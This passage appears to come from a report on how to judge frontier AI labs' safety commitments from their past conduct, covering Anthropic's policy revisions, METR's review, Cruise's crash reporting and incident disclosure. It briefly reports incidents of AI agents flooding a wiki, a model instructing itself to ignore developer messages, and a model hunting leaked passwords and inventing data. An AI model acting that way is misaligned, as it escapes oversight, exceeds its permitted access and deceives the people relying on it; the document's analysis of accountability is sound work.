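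Tesla, xAI and Amazon also blamed misuse. OpenAI's admission about long conversations weakens its version of that defense, because a distressed teenager might talk to a chatbot for hours. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that wrongful-death claims have since multiplied, against Google as well as OpenAI. These claims are allegations, and some people who use a chatbot every week will die by suicide regardless of what it tells them.

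In October 2025, OpenAI published a figure that a more defensive company might have withheld. It estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI has treated its critics less well. Until 2024 it asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticized the company. It dropped the practice after a journalist exposed it. In 2025 it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its plans, including Encode.

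OpenAI's most impressive decision came in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A careless company would be unlikely to hold back a finished model, because doing so costs money and gives competitors time. However, OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and it released a successor in November. The decision shows that its tests can stop a release, but they might not have stopped one a year earlier.

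### Anthropic's revised promises

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Other developers later adopted similar frameworks, so the policy's history is a good test of how long a voluntary commitment lasts.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that accompanied its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The revised standard no longer required protection against theft by some employees with privileged access. Anthropic announced the change and may have had sound reasons for it, since a determined insider is very hard to stop, but it made the change about a week before it released the model and had to meet the standard.

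Version 3.0, adopted in 2026, went further by removing Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. That argument, if correct, applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The index's reviewers urged the company to reverse the change but still gave its framework the highest grade of the nine. Because Anthropic publishes its revisions, outsiders can see exactly what it abandoned, but anyone who relied on the 2023 promise would still have been wrong about what the company would do once the promise became hard to keep.

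An outside review shows more about Anthropic's conduct than its policy does. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR assessed that claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

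METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critic see them and publish an unfavorable opinion. But the index and the White House study, which rank Anthropic first or second, used only public documents. If Anthropic looks worse when unpublished evidence is included, the other companies may too.

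## Which parts of a record deserve weight

A past event helps outsiders judge a lab's promise only if it is more common among companies that later break their promises than among companies that keep them. Many embarrassing events are no more common among companies that break their promises.

### How far one finding should move an estimate

Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to keep or break a commitment, then learns that it once hid a defect in an older product. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 60 percent of companies that later break commitments had hidden a defect before, compared with 30 percent of those that keep them. Among 100 companies of each kind, 60 that break their commitments and 30 that keep them would have hidden a defect. Since 60 of those 90 companies break their commitments, the observer's estimate of the chance that the lab will break its commitment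 should rise from 50 to 67 percent.

The general rule is to multiply the odds of a broken commitment by the ratio of the two percentages. Here the odds start at 1 to 1 and the ratio is 60/30, or 2, so the new odds are 2 to 1. If 50 percent of the companies that keep their commitments had also hidden a defect, the ratio would be only 1.2 and the estimate would rise to about 55 percent. If both groups had hidden defects equally often, the finding would not change the estimate, however shocking it was. Late model cards and blaming users are therefore weak evidence about any one lab, because so many companies have done both.

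The effect of a finding also depends on the starting estimate. A finding with a ratio of 2 raises an estimate of 10 percent to only 18 percent. Two independent findings with that ratio would raise an estimate of 50 percent to 80 percent. But Tesla's late crash reports and its missing file in the *Benavides* case may both come from the same poor record-keeping, so treating them as independent would overstate the case against the company.

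Nobody knows the likelihood ratio for AI developers. The research on restated accounts implies a ratio of roughly 1.5, which would raise an estimate from 50 percent to 60 percent.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

The best example of a hidden fault in an AI product comes from Cruise, a driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors that never built a frontier model. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

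Another driver started the accident, but Cruise's software was at fault for the dragging, and Cruise's staff did not tell officials about it. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that Cruise showed the state the day after the accident ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the rest of the footage on October 13. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it disputed this account.

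There is less dispute about what Cruise told NHTSA. In a video call that morning, technical problems kept the part of the recording that showed the dragging from playing, and Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging. Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day, but the written report it filed that afternoon omitted the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The report due ten days after the crash also omitted it. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise first described the dragging in writing on November 3, a month after the crash and ten days after California suspended its permits.

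Cruise handed over the video of the dragging on the first day, which a company determined to hide it would be unlikely to do. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, and it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. But Cruise didn't correct its written reports for a month, and it later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

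The California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits indefinitely, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, Newsday reported. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other executives the next month.

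The federal penalties came later and were small. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept two years of extra reporting. In November it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the two penalties equaled at most about 0.02 percent of its investment. In December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market. Losing the permits did far more damage than the fines, though the omission was not the only cause of the closure.

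California's reasoning also applies to frontier labs. The department wrote that Cruise's omission hindered the department's ability to evaluate the cars. A regulator that relies on a company's reports has to doubt all of them once it finds one misleading. Some doubt was justified here, because when Cruise reviewed its older crash reports, it found four more that needed extra detail about what the software had done, though all four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries.

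### How prosecutors and public buyers use a record

When federal prosecutors weigh a company's past misconduct in deciding whether to charge it, their handbook, the Justice Manual, tells them to give the most weight to recent US criminal cases and to misconduct involving the same staff or managers. They should generally give less weight to a criminal case that ended more than ten years before the new misconduct began, or to a civil or regulatory case that ended more than five years before. They should also ask whether the old and new misconduct had the same root cause. If the company is in a heavily regulated industry, they should compare it with similar companies, which partly corrects for the greater scrutiny such companies receive.

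In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy on self-reporting for nearly all its corporate criminal cases. A company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates and repairs the harm can normally avoid prosecution. It can lose that protection if there are aggravating circumstances, such as a criminal case over similar misconduct in the previous five years.

Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for what it did after the omission. It published the findings of its internal investigation, shared some legally privileged documents, made witnesses available and ensured that the employees it held responsible no longer worked there. Giving such credit encourages other companies to confess, but it also makes their later behavior harder to interpret. If a company cooperates because prosecutors reward it, that shows the company acts in its own interest, which is reassuring only where a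 lab faces similar rewards.

The time limits are also a compromise between fairness and convenience, and are not based on data about how long misconduct predicts more misconduct. An observer has no reason to ignore a six-year-old case if the same person still makes the decisions.

Public buyers apply a different test. US law allows federal contracts to go only to "responsible" companies, which must have, among other things, a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. This requirement survived the 2025 rewrite of federal purchasing rules because Congress had put it in a statute. Before a large award, the contracting officer checks a government database that covers the previous five years. The database mostly covers conduct connected with federal contracts and grants, so the verdicts against Meta over Instagram would not normally appear in it. The officer may consider other information,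 but only if they know about it and decide it is relevant.

An agency can also bar a company from new contracts, usually for up to three years. The rules say this is meant to protect the government, not to punish the company, so the official must decide whether the company is responsible now. The official considers whether the company reported the misconduct, disciplined those involved and improved its controls. A lab's promise raises a similar question about whether the lab is responsible now. But the government has only a few possible suppliers of frontier models, so an agency that needs a model may be reluctant to exclude any of them.

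### Which findings to weigh most

Hiding a fault deserves more weight than misjudging a difficult technical problem, because it shows how a company may treat the next bad test result, which outsiders will usually hear about only from the company. A misjudgment shows the limits of the company's engineers at the time, and they may since have improved. Intent is hard to prove, however, and one company's record can contain both negligence and deliberate concealment. Judge Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent with its crash file, and another judge found that it had deliberately withheld documents in a different lawsuit.

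How quickly a company corrects a false report often helps show whether the error was honest. Staff who have made an honest mistake usually correct it soon after they notice it. Cruise's employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian when they filed the first report, and each day without a correction made an honest mistake less likely. Outsiders can apply the same test to a model card or incident report if they can establish when the company learned of the error.

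A disclosure is better evidence of candor if it hurt the company and nobody else was about to make it. OpenAI's record in September 2026 contains both a failure and a partial success. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

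Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published accounts of six other incidents. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions into summaries of its own work, telling itself to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Fried and Sabin reported that another model searched GitHub for leaked passwords to online services, then invented earnings data when it could not find what it needed. Outsiders would probably never have discovered most of this. But OpenAI was under pressure to show that it had changed, and a company in that position can choose which embarrassments to reveal. The disclosure would have been stronger evidence if it had come before the wiki report.

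A remedy deserves more credit when outsiders have tested it. An independent audit showed that Microsoft's face software had improved, while Tesla's public figures on its Autopilot recall show only how many cars received the update. But companies can prepare for a known test, and outsiders can test only what they can access. They can try to get past Grok's image filters, but they can't check whether a lab's internal monitoring would detect a model evading its controls.

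It should matter whether the people who made the earlier decision are still at the company, for the reason given in the Justice Manual, which is that they may make the next one in the same way. But a change of staff is easy to overrate, because a company can dismiss a few executives and keep the pay and promotion rules that produced the problem. Records also tend to stay with a company's name when its people leave. Vogt co-founded a home robotics business in 2024, and a search of that company's record would not find Cruise's crash reports.

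Similar incentives matter at least as much as similar technology. Reducing notifications on Instagram and holding back a frontier model are very different engineering decisions, but both require the company to give up something it wants. Amazon gave up little when it stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020, so that decision is weak evidence of whether it would delay a valuable model. Few older products involved anything like the present race between labs, so most good records come from easier conditions, and a company that kept its promises then might still break one that requires a larger sacrifice. Bad conduct under those conditions is more informative, because a company that broke a promise when it had little to lose by keeping it is unlikely to keep a similar promise when it has more to lose.

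Recent conduct is usually more relevant than old conduct, because leaders, laws and products change. But the evidence about old cases is better, because lawyers have had years to obtain it. Outsiders should therefore start with a company's recent conduct and use its older record to decide how far to trust what it says about that conduct. If the company has misled the public about its research before, they should want independent confirmation of a reassuring safety report, though the report may well be accurate.

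How much a finding should change a decision depends on who is deciding. A regulator can use a weak warning to choose which lab to inspect first, since an unnecessary inspection does little harm. A hospital buying a model can ask for outside test results and the right to leave the contract if the developer weakens its safeguards. A voter can't demand either, and is better off asking whether the law lets someone check the developer's safety promises.

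### When a safeguard depends on a rival

All these criteria depend on a lab's conduct reflecting something about the lab itself. If competition determines what every lab does, a lab's record hardly matters. Suppose 90 percent of labs would break a burdensome promise once a rival pulled ahead. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 2 would then raise the estimate for one lab from 90 to about 95 percent, which would seldom change a decision.

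Some safety frameworks explicitly depend on what competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' policies referred, openly or by implication, to the risk their own models add beyond what others had already released.

| Company | Policy date | What the policy allowed or considered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
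| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It might adjust security if public models with similar abilities had weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model was critical only if the threat would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It counted the help a model gave beyond available tools, including open models |
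| Amazon | February 2025 | It counted the help a model gave beyond other public research and tools |

The reasoning behind these clauses is plausible. If anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, strict safeguards on a developer's own model may prevent very little harm and drive away customers. Anthropic said that the extra risk from lowering its safeguards would then be small, and that it would press the US government to regulate. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

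Williams and colleagues explain why a lab would find it hard to apply such a clause correctly. The lab would have to show that the rival's model was equally dangerous, that its safeguards were weaker, and that lowering the lab's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Labs struggle to measure the abilities of even their own models, and a rival may keep its safeguards secret. Even if the lab got the comparison right, the total risk could rise. Criminals may not know about the rival's model, or may find the two models more useful together than either alone. For harms such as suicide or bad medical advice, the number of people at risk grows with the number who use poorly protected models.

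Small concessions can also add up. Suppose five labs relax their safeguards in turn, and each change raises the total risk by an illustrative 10 percent. Every lab could describe its own step as minor, but the total risk would have risen by about 61 percent (1.1⁵ = 1.61). Williams and colleagues also describe a faster version, in which one careless developer prompts the others to lower their safeguards at once.

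Anthropic has since gone further by dropping its promise to pause alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its precautions match or exceed theirs.

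Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it would use its own judgment at the time. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so its promise may change.

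Clauses that let a lab lower its safeguards because of a rival make its record of kept promises less useful, since the lab could do so and still truthfully say it had followed its policy. An outsider therefore has to forecast what both the lab and its least careful serious competitor will do.

Competition explains only part of how labs behave. Grok produced sexualized images of real people on a scale that other leading chatbots apparently did not, although their developers faced the same market. OpenAI shelved a finished model while its rivals kept releasing theirs. A company's record helps predict such differences, but it is much less useful for predicting whether any lab would pause alone for months. Anyone who cares mainly about that would do better to put more effort into rules that bind all the labs.

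### Reform, rare disasters and clean records

Companies can reform, as many of the Dutch chemical companies did, and a scandal may prompt them to. But outsiders can easily mistake the temporary effect of a monitor for reform. Better evidence would be good conduct that continues after a settlement expires, or that extends to a product it never covered. Outsiders cannot get that evidence from Meta's agreement on teenagers for years.

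A more serious problem with predicting from past defects is that frequent small harms differ from a rare catastrophe. A robotaxi company can release a fix, count the incidents over the next month and try again if they continue. Waymo has worked this way with school buses and closed lanes, and so far the approach has caused few injuries. A lab cannot learn to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks this way, because it would have to let several happen. Long practice with minor failures might even do harm by leading managers to assume that they can always correct a problem after release.

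For this reason, the most relevant part of an older record is what the company did before anyone had proved serious harm. Meta had research on inappropriate contact with children in 2019, and Tesla knew years before the Autopilot recall that some drivers ignored the system's warnings. A frontier lab's warning signs will probably be just as ambiguous, perhaps an odd test result with several innocent explanations, so a company's response to early, uncertain evidence is a better guide to its future conduct than its behavior after a jury had ruled.

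A clean record may only mean that nobody looked. In the first example, 40 percent of the companies that break commitments and 70 percent of those that keep them had hidden no defects. If investigators found every hidden defect, a clean record would lower the estimated chance that a company breaks its commitments from 50 to 36 percent. If they found only half, 70 percent of the companies that break commitments and 85 percent of those that keep them would look clean, and the estimate would fall only to 45 percent. If they found one in ten, it would fall only to 49 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore deserve little credit for having no past recalls or face-recognition lawsuits.

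A discovered defect can still be good evidence when investigators miss most defects. If they find half the defects in each group, the calculated ratio is still 2. But the ratio is misleading when investigators look harder at some companies than at others, as they probably do with Tesla and Meta.

### Lobbying and kept promises

Some people who work on AI safety think that outsiders focus too much on published frameworks. They argue that these documents commit companies to very little, and that reassuring tests of current models are almost no guide to the risks of much more capable ones. They think a company's influence on regulation matters more than its own precautions, so they would judge it mainly by whether it supports binding rules and speaks openly about catastrophic risk. They also care whether a company keeps its promises, even unimportant ones. They would count xAI's missed deadline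 for its first framework against it mainly because xAI had set the deadline itself.

The opposing argument is that a framework shows whether a company has thought seriously about danger. A company that promises only to reduce a model's score on a biology test has understood less than one that promises to check whether determined attackers can get past its safeguards. Omissions can be informative too. In December 2025, METR found that only seven of the twelve published policies said the company would try to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. xAI's policy did not. Without that step, a model may look safer than it is. Frameworks have also served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

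Much of this disagreement stems from differing views on whether a lab's own preparations could make a much more capable model safe. People who think no current company could manage that will care mostly about whether a lab helps or hinders governments that want to stop such models from being built. The details of a framework will matter more to those who think better testing and monitoring could substantially lower the risk.

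Judging labs by their lobbying would change some of the rankings. When California debated the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk publicly supported it, and Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments. Musk looks better by this measure than Tesla's record suggests. But a company may support a law because it would burden competitors more, and taking a public position is easier than complying. xAI later sued California over a different law that requires developers to describe their training data.

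Kept promises are the better guide of the two, because an outsider is trying to predict whether the company will keep its promises. A useful list would include every dated, specific promise, what the company did by the deadline, and whether it weakened the promise beforehand. Delaying a profitable model should count for more than publishing a document on time, because it costs the company more.

### Making frontier records more informative

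Incident reporting would help most if companies had less say over what to report. Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a suspected case of misaligned behavior, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders, but those leaders have the most reason to worry about the company's reputation.

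A reporting deadline that starts when staff notice a problem also doesn't limit how long they take to notice it, just as Tesla's deadline doesn't start until the company receives notice of a crash. In OpenAI's first batch, the earliest incident happened in October 2025, according to Fried and Sabin, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six incidents as behavior observed in the previous six months. Both can be true if OpenAI took months to notice some of the behavior.

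The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines that OpenAI cannot change, giving companies five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the reports go to the authorities, not the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank and may protect details that attackers could use. Regulators could still publish the company's name, the date the incident began, the date staff noticed it, and a short description, which would be enough for outsiders to compare labs.

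Outside reviews deserve more weight when the reviewers see more than the public report contains and are free to say what they think. Anthropic's policy requires it to give reviewers its risk reports with almost nothing removed, and to ask them for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers also judge whether the public version leaves out anything important, and they may criticize Anthropic's conduct during the review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in its governance, can approve or reject the choice of reviewers. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good, so a company could pass that check and still release a dangerous model.

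In November 2026 OpenAI began letting staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Working inside the company could reveal far more than testing a finished product. The assessments would be more convincing if a regulator chose the assessors, because a group that depends on a lab for access may hesitate to publish harsh findings.

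Employees are often the first to know that a company's public account is wrong. Haugen's leak changed what outsiders knew about Instagram years before the trials did. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The full protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify.

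Company policies can fill part of that gap. Anthropic says it will protect staff who report possible breaches of its framework, give them more than one person or office to report to, and not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI also bans retaliation. Its policy lists violations of law and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but also invites reports of other problems. The missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident show that careless violations deserve the same attention.

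Regulators could borrow some ideas from NHTSA's order to Cruise. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report the miles its cars had driven in each area, its important software changes, and known traffic violations, ticketed or not. It also had to name the safety benchmarks it needed to meet before expanding, and those that would require it to cut back. A frontier lab could similarly report how much its models are tested and used, changes to safeguards, known failures that caused no harm, and the results that would make it stop. If every lab reported the same figures, outsiders could calculate failure rates and see whether a company that missed its own benchmark cut back.
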